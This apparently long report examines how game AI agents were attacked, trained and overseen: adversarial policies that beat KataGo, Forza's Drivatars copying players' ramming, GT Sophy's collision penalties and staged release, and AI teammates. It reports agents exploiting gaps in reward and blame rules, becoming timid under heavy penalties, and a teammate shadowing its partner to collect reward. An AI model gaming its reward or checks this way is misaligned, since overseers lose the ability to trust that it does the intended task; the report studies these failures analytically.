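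Fixing a known exploit is therefore not evidence that the agent can resist other exploits of the same kind. The same was true when OpenAI added one winning item combination to its first Dota 2 bot's training, and it is true of word filters for talking characters. Training a new attack against the repaired agent is a better test, but a failed attack can also mislead. In three of the nine rounds, the new adversary did poorly against its victim, which made the repair look successful. The final adversary beat all three of those victims, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training.

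A defence can still be useful if attacking it takes enough compute. The separately trained ring attack won 81% of games against the nine-round victim at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought much more training of this kind might make KataGo take too much compute to exploit. Repairing a known weakness also takes relatively little compute, since finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. The defence made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, as the original won 66% of its games against the nine-round victim, but a studio whose agent is already too strong for most players could accept that.

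Attacks take less compute, however, when attackers can build on earlier ones. The adversary that beat the May 2024 KataGo started from one that had beaten the May 2023 version. The additional training took about 293 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.7% of the compute used for the May 2024 KataGo. Once someone has found a method, other players may not need a computer to use it. Pelrine reproduced several of the newer attacks by hand, although the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the gift attack as hard for people to learn when KataGo searches more deeply.

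For a studio, how easily players can copy an exploit matters more than how hard it is to discover. Few people would spend months of computing time to gain rating points, but one person could do so and publish a video showing how the exploit works. A defence that leaves only attacks requiring great precision may be good enough for a casual game, but it would be a poor choice for a tournament with large prizes.

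### From the laboratory to a live game

The researchers had advantages that players on a ladder usually lack. The agent they attacked was frozen, they could query it freely, and nobody stopped them from trying again. TechSpot reports that more than a million games were played against KataGo. At 30 minutes each, a million games would take one account 57 years of nonstop play. An operator might also notice a series of strange, similar games and suspend the account or withdraw the agent.

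These obstacles mainly make exploits harder to discover. Pelrine used the finished method under normal conditions on a public server. An operator who saw only a few such games might take them for ordinary losses. Regularly switching between versions of an agent could disrupt a finely tuned adversary, but would do less against a person who understands a weakness the versions share.

Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while attackers are still learning to exploit it. Attackers would then have no fixed target, but the studio would lose the advantages of overseeing a frozen policy.

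## Forza's Drivatars: opponents that learned from players

Turn 10 Studios gave up the advantages of a frozen policy in November 2013, when it released Forza Motorsport 5, a racing game whose computer-controlled drivers, called Drivatars, kept learning from the people who played it. The studio reversed that decision in its 2023 game, Forza Motorsport, whose Drivatars learned during development and did not copy players. People complained about reckless opponents under both designs, so the series helps show which faults an agent picks up from its users and which it can develop without them.

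### How a Drivatar learned

Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, England, created the first Drivatars for the original Forza Motorsport in 2005. Each player trained a Drivatar on their own console, and nobody else's driving affected it. In Engadget's *Forza Motorsport 5's 'Drivatar' system fine-tunes the competition*, Dan Greenawalt, who led the series for many years, compared it to a Tamagotchi, a toy pet.

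For Forza Motorsport 5, Turn 10 moved the system to Microsoft's servers, where it could learn from everyone who played online. It worked roughly like this:

1. The game recorded how a person drove, including how late they braked, how they used the throttle, how they took each corner and how they reacted to nearby cars.
2. The servers pooled the records and found patterns in what people did and where they did it.
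3. Each player's own driving determined which of these patterns their Drivatar would use.
4. Other people's consoles downloaded the Drivatar and raced it under its owner's name. The owner earned credits for these races.

Greenawalt explained the second and third steps in an interview quoted in Operation Sports' *Forza Motorsport 5 Interview Game Director Talks Drivatar Customization More*. His example was brake-checking, or braking suddenly in front of a car that is following closely. The system did not need a label for this behavior. If, say, 300,000 people in a million did it, the system could learn on which tracks, in which cars and around which opponents they tended to do it. An individual Drivatar would brake-check only if its owner had trained it to.

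Pooling also let a Drivatar race on tracks and in cars that its owner had never tried. The system tracked 12 types of segment and turn, according to *AI and Games how Drivatars work*, cormack12's forum summary of a video about the technology. A player's habits in one hairpin could presumably guide their Drivatar through another. This account is second-hand, and cormack12 notes that the details were never fully public.

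The system needed a lot of driving before it worked well. Siliconera reported that Forza Motorsport 5 shipped with Drivatars trained by Turn 10's staff and some community members. Greenawalt expected it to be a different game a month after launch. A player in the forum thread *Are you glad to hear drivatars are coming to horizon 2?* recalled that the Drivatars caused havoc in the first week but later drove like people.

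Drivatars generalised better to new cars than to new weather. When Turn 10 put its old Drivatars into Forza Motorsport 6, which had new physics, they learned to drive the cars the same day, Greenawalt said in Gamereactor's *Your Forza 5 and Horizon 2 Drivatars are already racing*. But Forza Motorsport 5 had no rain, so its players left no record of how to drive through the sequel's deep puddles. Turn 10 warned that the Drivatars might handle them badly at first, according to GamesRadar+'s *The AI drivers in Forza 6 think rain is weird*.

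### What players taught it

Microsoft at first advertised some rough driving as a sign that the system worked. According to Xbox Wire's *Forza Horizon 2*, some Drivatars might bounce off the player's car in tight turns. Greenawalt counted brake-checking as "race craft". He also said that fast drivers cut corners more, and that Drivatars had learned from them where and how to do it, according to GamingBolt's *Forza Motorsport 5’s Drivatar Won’t Emulate Cheaters, Divided into Seven Difficulty Levels* (2013). In Forza Horizon 2, part of a sister series set in open country, Drivatars found cross-country shortcuts that surprised and pleased the developers.

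Many players were unhappy with how Drivatars drove. One player, in a Forza forum thread titled *I know why Drivatars are broken*, described Drivatars that almost stopped in front of them at over 190 miles per hour or swerved across the whole track to ram them. Before the game's release, Greenawalt had denied that Turn 10 trained Drivatars to run into people. He said that players often cut in front of a Drivatar and braked, and that it hit them because it had human reaction times. That could explain a collision from behind, but not a swerve across the track.

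By September 2015, Turn 10's creative director, Bill Giese, was more open about what players had taught the system. He told GamesRadar+ that people in career mode, where all the opponents are Drivatars, would bounce off other cars or hit them side-on to win. People who mostly raced against other humans drove more politely and produced cleaner Drivatars. When these players tried career mode, they faced Drivatars that career players had trained.

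Career mode gave people good reasons to drive badly. One player in the forum thread described starting 14th and having two or three laps to pass 11 cars and win gold. Nobody in the other cars would be annoyed if the player barged through. The Drivatars learned from races in which collisions had few consequences, then raced against people who minded being hit. They were meant to reproduce what players did, so common bad habits were part of what they were meant to learn. Chatbots that learn from users' ratings can go wrong in a similar way.

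Turn 10's rule for rewinds probably made this worse. Forza lets players rewind a few seconds and try again after a mistake. The thread quotes Greenawalt as saying that the Drivatar recorded only the first attempt, so that nobody could build a flawless profile by repeating every corner. This gave an accurate picture of a player's skill, but if someone hit a car, rewound and passed it cleanly, their Drivatar learned the collision. Another player said they had to use rewind because the Drivatars were so bad. If that was common, rough Drivatars and rough human driving could have reinforced each other, though nobody appears to have measured this.

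Even a small share of aggressive Drivatars could have spoiled many races. Suppose one in 20 tended to ram people, and the game picked opponents at random. The chance that at least one of the 13 cars ahead of a player starting 14th was a rammer would be

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49%

### Filters, limits and a switch

Turn 10 excluded some behaviour before the system could learn from it. A community manager told Siliconera that recording stopped if a player turned round and drove against the traffic. A rule like this works when the offence is easy to define, but deliberate ramming is much harder to distinguish from a clumsy attempt to pass, which any learner will sometimes make.

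Dexerto's *Forza developers reveal how they make super realistic AI drivers*, which reports on a 2020 interview with Greenawalt, says that the move to servers brought in so much data that the Drivatars began to show "weird inaccuracies". The developers responded by classifying and refining it.

Other limits restricted what a Drivatar could do on the track, whatever its owner had taught it. The forum summary by cormack12 lists spinning in circles, driving backwards and using other cars as brakes among the forbidden behaviours. Greenawalt said in the 2020 interview that a stranger's Drivatar could not deliberately hit a player's car. That was a sensible compromise, since players may enjoy being rammed by a friend's Drivatar but be infuriated when a stranger's does it.

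Forza Motorsport 6 gave players an option to make Drivatars more professional, so that, in Greenawalt's words, "they won't drive like jerks". He said fans had asked for it, but they had to wait until the game came out in September 2015, almost two years after Forza Motorsport 5. The option also let the developers avoid deciding for everyone how aggressive opponents should be, but it only helped players who found it and switched it on.

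These controls made Drivatars less like their owners. One player wrote in the forum thread *Drivatar tech and behavior* that a nephew would ram them at the first chance, but his Drivatar had its "sharp edges" sanded off. When a player drives dangerously, a developer can't make the imitation safer without making it less faithful.

By then it was unclear how much Drivatars still copied players. Players of Forza Horizon 4 argued about this in *This isnt burnout!*, and some insisted that the opponents were generic. In Forza Motorsport 7, released in 2017, Drivatars followed about three lines that designers had drawn for each circuit and could only brake or accelerate fully, according to PC Gamer's *Forget all that 'Car-PG' stuff*. They could still have copied some habits while following those lines, but a collision in one of these later games is poor evidence that a Drivatar learned the behavior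 from its owner.

### Why Turn 10 stopped copying players

Turn 10 announced the change in July 2023. In *Forza Motorsport's New AI and Physics Make Every Race Competitive*, Esaki (2023) said the studio wanted less aggressive opponents that could match the fastest humans. Copying players worked against both aims. Wccftech's *Forza Motorsport Features Machine Learning Powered AI* reported from Esaki's presentation that it had reproduced unsafe drivers as well as careful ones. Drivatars still had the names and cars of players' friends but no longer drove like them.

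The new design had two parts. A controller operated the throttle, brake and steering, and a driving line told it which path to follow, where to brake and how fast to enter and leave each corner. Greenawalt explained in a magazine preview carried by Readly (2023) that machine learning trained the controller and an optimiser produced the lines. To find the fastest line, the computer drove each track 26,000 times. In simplified form, it was looking for

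ℓ* = argmin T(ℓ)

where T(ℓ) is the lap time for a given car and track when the car follows line ℓ. Lap time is easy to measure and hard for players to corrupt. But a line that is fastest on an empty track may be a poor choice when several other cars want to use it.

All of the learning happened before release, at what Greenawalt called "build time and not run time". Because the policy was then frozen, Turn 10 could test it, and players could not teach it to misbehave. It could still make mistakes, such as braking too late and sliding wide. Esaki said these arose naturally and were not scripted.

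Turn 10 also removed rubber banding, hidden changes that keep a race close. In earlier games, if Drivatars got too far ahead, the game could slow them by adding weight to their cars or altering their aerodynamics. Removing this made races fairer and easier to interpret, since an opponent's speed now reflected its car and driving. But it also meant the game could no longer slow the leaders if the rest of the field got stuck.

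### Crowding at the first corner

The trouble was visible before the game came out on 10 October 2023. In a preview, PC Gamer predicted "armageddon" at an early corner of the Kyalami circuit and begged Turn 10 not to tone it down. The studio responded to complaints about the chaos in a statement that eTeknix's *Forza Motorsport Lays Out 2024 Update Plans, Acknowledging Its Issues* (2024) dates to 9 January. In it, Forza (2024) acknowledged that players had seen Drivatars brake abruptly, accelerate too little out of corners and stick too closely to their lines. The studio's priorities were to reduce aggression and produce a cleaner start into the first corner, where many of these problems were worst.

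A second post later that month, which TechPowerUp news editor T0@st reproduced in full, said that Drivatars were bunching up around the first corner, letting the first few cars build "insurmountable leads". Rubber banding might have hidden the problem by slowing the leaders, but it would not have stopped the bunching.

Turn 10 said it was testing fixes, but its list of changes planned for the February update did not include them. Both items under "AI" in that list concerned the computer driving the player's own car off the track, mostly when the player skipped a lap. Over the following year, the studio improved passing, reduced unnecessary braking and made cars follow their lines less strictly. Turn 10 Studios' *Forza Motorsport Update 14 Release Notes* (2024), published on 4 November, also mention tuning Drivatars for oval tracks.

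The main fix took much longer. Turn 10 Studios explained in *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (30 April 2025) that Drivatars in traffic often left their optimised line to find another, and could then collide, leave the track or merge back awkwardly. They were in conditions that their training covered poorly, as OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot was when visitors lured it into odd situations.

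Update 20, scheduled for May 2025, introduced a system trained on several lines of traffic. A Drivatar could now move smoothly from one fast line to another when a car blocked its way. Turn 10 also promised better race starts and collision avoidance. Letting the car change lines is a more convincing fix than penalizing every collision, because it gives the car another route. Penalizing every collision had made early versions of Sony's racing agent GT Sophy overcautious.

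The repair came 19 months after release and 16 months after the January statement. Part of the delay is understandable. Turn 10 built lines for each track layout and type of car, so changing the method required a lot of computing and testing. The studio also said it did not want to sacrifice stability. Bad driving by a computer opponent is a nuisance, so the studio could wait for scheduled updates, but a studio whose agent did more serious harm would need a faster way to limit or withdraw it.

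It is unclear how well Update 20 worked, because Turn 10's post describes what the new system should do and the studio does not seem to have published results. Forza's *FM Release Notes and Fixed Issues* (2025) list a hotfix of 25 June 2025 as the current version. Harrison-Lord (2026) reported in *The face of Forza has retired* that Microsoft merged its two Forza studios in September 2026, effectively ending Turn 10, and that Greenawalt then retired. Further work on the 2023 game's Drivatars therefore looks unlikely.

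### Forza Horizon 6 and bowie knife99

Playground Games, the other Forza studio, released Forza Horizon 6 in May 2026. Within a week, a Drivatar named bowie knife99 was notorious for ramming people, according to Windows Central's *WHY IS HE ALWAYS BULLYING ME*. On 22 May, Playground acknowledged a different complaint in *Thank You for Playing Forza Horizon 6!* (2026), that Drivatars were sometimes too fast at higher difficulty levels. A June patch adjusted the difficulty and fixed a problem with how Drivatars behaved at the start of a race. Gould, in *Forza Horizon 6's latest patch may have quelled Bowie Knife99's rage*, hoped that this would reduce ramming on the start line, but Playground did not claim this in the patch notes.

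Sources disagree on how these Drivatars were trained. Gfinity Esports' *Forza Horizon 6 Players Are Being Terrorized by a Rogue Drivatar* describes them as recreations of real players, while Game Industry Library says they were trained with reinforcement learning, without human data, and only borrow players' names. The library's account would fit the direction Turn 10 took in 2023, but it is a second-hand summary, and Playground's May post does not explain the training.

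If Drivatars now use only players' names, people may blame a real player for driving that isn't based on theirs. If Drivatars still copy how people drive, the players who have been ramming bowie knife99 in revenge could be training their own Drivatars to ram.

The episode is weak evidence of how often Drivatars misbehave. Once a name becomes a joke, people look out for it and share clips, while similar crashes involving other Drivatars get less attention. Some people also enjoy the behaviour. Windows Central's writer hoped Playground would leave bowie knife99 alone, and Top Gear's *Forza Motorsport developer promises to improve the AI, car progression and penalties* (2024) said aggressive opponents had not spoiled its reviewers' enthusiasm for the earlier game.

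### Which faults came from players?

The evidence is clearest where the developers explained the cause themselves.

| Fault | Likely source | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brake-checking in Forza Motorsport 5 | Players | Greenawalt described how the system learned it |
| Ramming in Forza Motorsport 5 | Players, at least in part | Giese linked it to career players' conduct |
| Poor driving in rain in Forza Motorsport 6 | Missing data | Turn 10 predicted it before release |
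| First-corner crowding in the 2023 game | The new design | The Drivatars no longer copied players |
| Collisions away from the trained line in the 2023 game | The new design | Turn 10 traced them to driving in traffic |
| Ramming in Forza Horizon 6 | Unknown | Accounts of the training conflict |

The 2023 game also weakens the claim that players' driving caused the aggression in the earlier games. Its Drivatars did not copy players, yet they were aggressive enough that Turn 10 made reducing the aggression a priority. Some of the ramming in Forza Motorsport 5 could therefore have come from the difficulty of driving in a crowd, and would have happened even if every player had driven politely. We can't tell how much by comparing the two games, because Turn 10 changed the physics, the controller and the lines as well as the source of the training.

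Turn 10 had the means to find out more. *Off With Their Assists* (Debeauvais, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2014), which Greenawalt co-wrote, analysed records of 24 million races by more than 200,000 people in Forza Motorsport 4. But it covered how people used driving aids, such as automatic gear changes, and not how computer opponents behaved. The 2023 game also had a system for identifying collisions and assigning fault, which Turn 10 Studios' *In the Garage* describes as based on machine learning. The system was meant to penalise drivers, and players complained that its judgements were inconsistent, but counting collisions would not have required deciding who was to blame.

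With such a count, the studio could have compared first-corner collisions per race before and after Update 20, on the same tracks and at the same difficulty. To test for copying in the older games, it could have raced all the Drivatars against identical opponents and checked whether people who often hit other cars had Drivatars that did the same.

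## Gran Turismo Sophy: from research agent to game feature

Gran Turismo Sophy, or GT Sophy, is a racing agent built by Sony's research company Sony AI and Polyphony Digital, the studio behind the Gran Turismo games. Unlike Forza's early Drivatars, which picked up aggression from the players they copied, GT Sophy learned by reinforcement learning, so its developers had to put good racing manners into the reward. It beat some of the world's best Gran Turismo players in 2021, and Sony has since released it in stages to players of Gran Turismo 7.

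### What the agent observes and controls

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the original agent, which raced in Gran Turismo Sport on the PlayStation 4. The game sent the agent numbers rather than a picture of the track. These gave its car's speed and acceleration, the load on each tyre and how much the tyres were slipping. The agent also had a map of the road ahead, with 60 points along each edge and 60 along the centre line, covering about the next six seconds of driving. It received the position, speed and acceleration of nearby cars, including those behind.

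The agent set the steering and the throttle or brake ten times a second, each as a number between −1 and 1. Unlike human players, it could not change gear or adjust the traction control, but it reacted within about 30 milliseconds, compared with a commonly quoted 200 to 250 for professional athletes. Versions that the researchers retrained with a 250-millisecond delay still beat the best human lap times, so fast reactions do not explain the agent's speed.

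### Rewards for speed

Gran Turismo ran only in real time, so the researchers trained the agent on 10 to 20 consoles at once, each with up to 20 cars on the track. Driving alone, the agent learned within hours to complete a lap, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of players. It took at least nine more days to cut the last few tenths of a second from its lap time.

The main reward was for progress. If l is the car's distance along the centre line and l′ is its distance a tenth of a second later, the reward for that step was

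R(progress) = l′ − l

The agent earned no progress reward while it was off the track, which reduced the incentive to cut corners. It also lost reward for leaving the track or touching a wall:

R(off track) = −t(off) · v²

R(wall) = −t(wall) · v²

Here t is the time spent off the track or against the wall during the step, and v is the car's speed. Because v is squared, the penalty for leaving the track at 200 km/h was four times the penalty at 100 km/h. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, the squared penalty would have become very large, so the researchers used v without squaring it. They doubled this penalty at two difficult chicanes, which are tight sequences of bends. On the other two tracks, they also penalised sliding tyres.

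These terms produced a fast driver with little reason to overtake, because it could collect plenty of progress reward by following a quick opponent. The researchers therefore added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground to them. Without the penalty, the agent could have earned the bonus repeatedly by dropping back and passing the same car.

### Why sportsmanship was hard to reward

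Racing cars may touch occasionally, and human stewards decide which contact deserves a penalty. The rules are ambiguous, and the stewards consider context, such as how the contact affected each car's race. GT Sophy received data from the game on when two cars had touched, but not on who was at fault.

The researchers first tried to assign blame from the details of each collision. The more precisely they tried to do this, the worse the results were, and stewards and test drivers judged the agents much too aggressive. Wurman and colleagues do not explain why, but a likely reason is that any rule for blame leaves some harmful contact unpunished, and the agents learn to make that contact during training.

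They then penalised every collision, whoever caused it. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, simply raising this penalty made the agent very timid. A simplified calculation shows the problem. Suppose that a successful pass earns b, a collision costs c, and the chance of a collision is q. Trying to pass is worthwhile if

b > q · c, or q < b / c

If the penalty for a collision is twice the reward for a pass, the agent should attempt passes with up to a 50% chance of contact. If the penalty is 100 times the reward, the agent should attempt only passes with a chance below 1%, and in close racing against people the risk may never be that low. No penalty size solves this, because a fair pass that goes wrong receives the same penalty as a reckless one.

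For the final races, the researchers kept a fixed penalty for any contact and added two more specific ones. The first applied when the agent ran into a car ahead, and it grew with the square of the difference in speed, so a gentle tap drew only a small penalty. They used the second only on the Circuit de la Sarthe. It applied when the agent hit another car from behind or from the side on a straight, or collided in a bend without having been hit from behind. When the researchers removed parts of this scheme in experiments, the agent became noticeably more aggressive.

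All of these penalties concern contact. An anonymous referee in Nature's *Peer Review File* argued that etiquette, as the paper discussed it, seemed to mean only that certain collisions were not allowed. That fairly describes the reward, which did not directly discourage unpleasant driving that involved no contact, such as weaving in front of a faster car.

### People as the last filter

The researchers relied on human judgement to catch what the reward missed. Training never settled on one final agent, because a later version might be slightly better at one skill and slightly worse at another. They saved thousands of versions and narrowed them down in stages:

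1. Software compared the versions on lap time, collisions and leaving the track, and kept the best.
2. The remaining versions took a set of driving tests, such as race starts.
3. A committee of people studied the scores, charts and videos and picked the most competitive and best-behaved.
4. Those versions raced one another, and the committee looked again at results and collisions.
5. Test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced the finalists, and their opinions counted in the final choice.

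Another referee considered the work less impressive because people had guided it at so many points, including this one. That is a reasonable scientific criticism, but human guidance is useful for overseeing an agent because test drivers can object to behaviour that nobody thought to measure. Its weakness is the labour it requires, which was manageable for three combinations of car and track.

### Practising against imperfect drivers

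Self-play alone did not prepare GT Sophy to race people. A person may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than a copy of the agent would. An agent that does not expect this will hit the person from behind and receive the penalty, even though the person's imprecision contributed to the crash.

The researchers therefore used a mixture of opponents, including agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers. Agents that trained only against the built-in drivers became too aggressive, and those that trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive.

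Some skills also needed deliberate practice. To make a slingshot pass, a driver follows closely behind another car on a long straight to reduce air resistance, then pulls out and overtakes. If every training opponent kept to the right, the agent would learn to pass only on the left, and a person could block it by driving on that side. With advice from a retired competitive player, the researchers set up such situations and used scripted opponents that drove on chosen lines. When the agent lost control during a test on the Circuit de la Sarthe, they saved the moment just before the mistake and had the agent practise from there.

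### The two matches of 2021

On 2 July 2021, GT Sophy beat three leading players in time trials by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap. Four copies then raced a team of four top Japanese players on three tracks and lost 86–70. In the rematch on 21 October, GT Sophy won 104–52.

Between the matches, the researchers enlarged the network, revised the training, made small changes to the observations and rewards, and improved the mixture of opponents. Because they made these changes together, the score does not show how much each one helped. Separate experiments showed that the practice scenarios and the passing bonus both mattered.

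GT Sophy won, but it received two penalties for excessive contact on the Circuit de la Sarthe, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings. These numbers are too small to show which side drove more fairly, but they show that a heavily tested agent could still break the rules in a single race.

The start was the hardest part of the race. Eight cars set off from a standstill and soon reached a chicane. Eight copies of GT Sophy could get through it fairly smoothly, but when people were in the race there was always some bumping. The researchers used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one afterwards, much as OpenAI had combined two versions of its Dota 2 bot. The leading GT Sophy still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, but it recovered and won the race.

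GT Sophy also took the first chance to pass on a straight, even when this left the other driver room to pass it back. The training settings help explain this. Each tenth of a second of delay multiplied a reward by 0.9896, so after ten seconds it counted for

0.9896¹⁰⁰ ≈ 35%

of its original value, and after a minute for about 0.2%. A patient move that paid off a lap later had almost no effect on what the agent learned. A third referee saw three GT Sophys fall behind the other cars while running close together, and suspected that badly timed attempts to pass were the cause.

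### Race Together

Beating champions did not make GT Sophy a suitable opponent for ordinary players. Before releasing it, Sony and Polyphony Digital tested it with people ranging from novices to professional racers, according to a press release accompanying an exhibition race in Monaco (Sony AI, 2022). The press release quotes Takuma Miyazono, one of the 2021 opponents, as saying that GT Sophy's etiquette was improving, but it includes no collision figures to support this.

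The first public version ran from February to late March 2023 as a temporary event in Gran Turismo 7, only on the PlayStation 5. Polyphony Digital's *Announcing 'Race Together', a New Time-Limited Event Featuring Gran Turismo Sophy!* describes four races, each against four GT Sophy cars, with three difficulty levels and a separate one-on-one mode. Sony fixed the cars and tracks. Players first had to reach Collector Level 6 by playing the game, so complete beginners could not enter.

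Players knew they were racing an AI and had chosen to. Emoticons above its cars indicated how it was reacting to events on the track. These could help a player anticipate the agent's behaviour only if they reflected what the policy was about to do, and Polyphony Digital did not explain how the game selected them.

Sony hoped to learn from people's posts on social media, according to Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* (2023). Such posts can show what annoys people, but not how common the annoyance is.

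The event was also an engineering test. In 2021, the agent had run on a separate computer connected to the console. For the event, its network had to fit on the PlayStation 5 and make decisions there while the console ran the game. Sony AI (2023) reported that it learned from the event how well this worked and used those lessons to guide the agent's full integration. It also said players wanted GT Sophy as a permanent feature that suited every level of skill.

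### From four cars to more than 340

Version 2.0 followed in November 2023 with no end date. GT Sophy could now drive more than 340 cars on nine tracks, and players could race against it in 95% of the game's car models. According to Polyphony Digital's *'Gran Turismo Sophy 2.0' Now Available in Gran Turismo 7!*, players could choose it only in Quick Race mode and on one layout of each track. The older computer drivers remained in the same menu, so players who disliked GT Sophy could switch back to them.

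Although the rollout was staged, this step was much larger than that implies. Race Together had four combinations of car and track, while up to 340 cars on nine tracks gives up to 3,060. In the original research, an agent that could race in traffic took at least seven days to train for one combination. At seven days each, training separate agents for all 3,060 would have taken a single set of consoles almost 59 years. Sony must have trained agents that could handle many combinations, but it has not explained how in its announcements. A committee also could not have watched each combination as closely as the researchers watched the agents of 2021.

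In March 2025, Polyphony Digital announced GT Sophy 2.1, which let players put the agent into custom races on 19 tracks and set the rates of tyre wear and fuel use (*Gran Turismo Sophy 2.1 Arrives, Adding Support to Custom Races!*, 2025). Players could also choose the agent's cars, upgrade their parts and change their tuning (Sony AI, 2025), though some settings remained restricted. A later update added one more circuit, High-Speed Ring (PlayStation Blog, *Gran Turismo 7 Update 1.61 available today*).

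Custom races reduced Sony's control more than the extra tracks did. In Quick Race, the game had picked GT Sophy's cars to suit the player's, but in custom races players could create pairings and tunings that nobody at Sony had tried. An overseer who can't test every setup can test the extremes, such as the fastest car with the most worn tyres, and block any settings that cause problems. Sony may have kept the remaining restrictions for this reason, but it has not explained them.

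### Version 3.0

Sony removed some of this freedom when it introduced version 3.0 on 4 December 2025. The new agent was available only in the Power Pack, a $29.99 PlayStation 5 add-on with 50 new races, some of them 24 hours long, according to PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Spec III & Power Pack DLC available December 4*. Gamer Matters' *Gran Turismo 7 Spec III Free Update And Power Pack Paid DLC* (2025) noted that players had to choose from a set selection of cars and could not bring their own. The older version remained in the main game.

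Selling the new version separately was presumably a commercial decision, but it also limited how many people encountered the new agent. The set cars and races made it easier to test the agent under the conditions it would face. A race lasting many hours gives an agent far more chances to make a rare mistake than a sprint does.

GT Sophy's next expansion is due on 10 December 2026 in Spec IV Part 2. Yamauchi (2026), head of Polyphony Digital, announced the free two-part update in *Gran Turismo 7 Spec IV update launching in two parts*. According to TecStudio's *Gran Turismo 7 recebe sete carros e Autumn Ring em atualização* (2026), GT Sophy 3.0 will no longer be exclusive to the Power Pack and will gain grid starts, wet tracks and more circuits. Nelva (2026), in *Gran Turismo 7 Reveals Spec IV Part 2 Update and More*, also lists updates to GT Sophy but gives no details.

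| Release | What players could race | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Race Together, February 2023 | Four set combinations of car and track | About a month, minimum player level |
| 2.0, November 2023 | More than 340 GT Sophy cars on nine tracks | Quick Race only, one layout per track |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Custom races on 19 tracks | Some settings |
| 3.0, December 2025 | 50 new races | Paid pack, set selection of cars |
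| 3.0 in the free update, due December 2026 | More circuits, grid starts and wet tracks | Not yet announced |

Introducing grid starts and rain late makes sense. Crowded first corners had caused problems for GT Sophy in 2021 and for Forza's Drivatars in 2023, and Turn 10 had expected rain to cause problems for Drivatars that had learned only on dry tracks.

### Slowing a superhuman agent

Sony initially made GT Sophy beatable by giving people better cars. In Race Together, according to Sony AI, the player's car had a performance advantage except in the one-on-one mode, where the cars were equal. The agent could drive at its best, and a person could still catch it on the straights.

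This is safer than making an agent drive badly on purpose, because a deliberate mistake, such as braking too late, could send its car into the player. An early, half-trained version would not have made a good opponent for beginners either. The original agent was already faster than most players after a day or two of training, and a much earlier version would have struggled to stay on the track. The disadvantage of a better car is that winning is weaker evidence of the player's driving skill.

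It is less clear how Sony slowed the later versions. Polyphony Digital described version 2.0 as adjustable for players of all levels, and Sony AI said it had trained the agent to balance competitiveness with sportsmanship and finesse. Neither explained what changes when a player selects an easier setting. If Sony used different policies for different levels, each would need its own collision tests, because an agent that avoids collisions at full speed may not avoid them when trained to drive more slowly.

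### What Sony disclosed about faults

Sony's promotional announcements of versions 2.0 and 2.1 describe players' reactions only as support, praise or requests for more. They list no driving faults or fixes, and they omit the number of people who gave feedback and the share of it that was negative. The lack of complaints in the announcements isn't evidence that players had none, since a company has little reason to publicize them.

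According to Sony AI, many players said that GT Sophy was like a human opponent, but human opponents also block and bump, so these favourable reports do not show whether it raced cleanly. As with Forza, collisions per race would have been better evidence. Sony already had a rough measure, because the researchers had used collision counts to choose between agents in 2021.

### Staged release or a narrow task?

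Sony has not mentioned any serious incident involving GT Sophy in its announcements. If there were none, the main reason is that its task is narrow. GT Sophy can only drive, and it races people who have chosen it as an opponent. The worst it can normally do is spoil a race, and that would have been true even if Sony had released it for every car and track on the first day. Turn 10 released its 2023 Drivatars to all its players at once, and they frustrated players at the first corner for months but caused no harm beyond the game.

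The staged release probably did more to improve the driving than the option to choose the older drivers did. It gave Sony a month of public use before the agent became permanent, and it left difficult conditions for later versions. But Sony also had more time to train the agent between releases, so better driving in a later version would not show that the staging itself had helped. A studio would still be wise to copy the option, which takes little work and makes an agent easier to withdraw.

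Sony also controlled who could connect an agent to the game. At the time of the Nature paper, commercial copies of Gran Turismo did not include a working version of the interface that GT Sophy used, and Polyphony Digital had given access to only a few universities and research centres. Restricting access made it harder for players to enter their own agents in online races, as cheaters did with Nexto in Rocket League. Gradual releases or a better reward would not have made this harder.

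## AI teammates: trials and surveys with human partners

Developers can judge an opponent such as GT Sophy largely by how well and how cleanly it plays. A teammate can play very well and still be a poor partner, for example if it ignores the human player on its team. Developers therefore need to test whether that player is better off with the agent, which is harder to measure than a win rate.

### OpenAI Five as a partner

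During the OpenAI Five Arena in 2019, people played 35,466 cooperative games with the agent, about 83% of all games played, according to Engadget. The event drew 30,937 players across the cooperative and competitive modes.

The agent had trained only with copies of itself, never with a person. OpenAI had considered staging a cooperative match at The International but assumed the agent would need special training first. It was surprised by how well the agent coped without any.

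Testers told OpenAI that they felt supported, learned from the agent and generally had fun. One of them, the Dota commentator Sheever, described a moment when an AI-controlled hero died trying to help her. She said it had acted as if she knew what she was doing, when she didn't. "He believed in me," she added. She enjoyed the moment, but the agent may have misjudged her skill because all its previous teammates had been as good as it was.

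The number of games shows that many people wanted to try an AI teammate, but not that it helped them. OpenAI didn't say how many testers it had asked, and the published totals include no win rate for the cooperative games.

### What players want besides winning

In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Gao, Liu and colleagues at Tencent tried to define what a good teammate should do for a person. They began by surveying 30 experienced Honor of Kings players, half in the top 1% of players and half in the top 30%. Each could vote for up to five of eight goals and add others.

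The most popular goal was a high MVP score, which measures individual performance. It got more votes than winning the match. The other three goals in the top five were taking part in team fights, having highlights (killing several opponents in quick succession) and collecting resources. A teammate trained only to win could get in the way of all four personal goals, for instance by taking a monster that the player wanted to kill.

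The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for the player's success as well as its own. It would then try to maximise

J = E[G + α · G(human)]

G is the agent's usual return, which comes from things like gold, kills and destroying the enemy base. G(human) is the corresponding total for the player's four personal goals. α sets how much those goals count, and E is the average over many matches.

This worked badly in simulation. The agent followed its partner around for the whole game, apparently because staying close raised the partner's participation and highlights. Its win rate fell so far that the researchers left it out of the trial with people. The formula also rewards the agent for things its partner would have achieved anyway.

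### Rewarding only the agent's contribution

The researchers' solution was to subtract what the player would have achieved without the extra help. They called the remainder the human gain:

Δ(s, a) = E[G(human) | s, a] − V₀(s)

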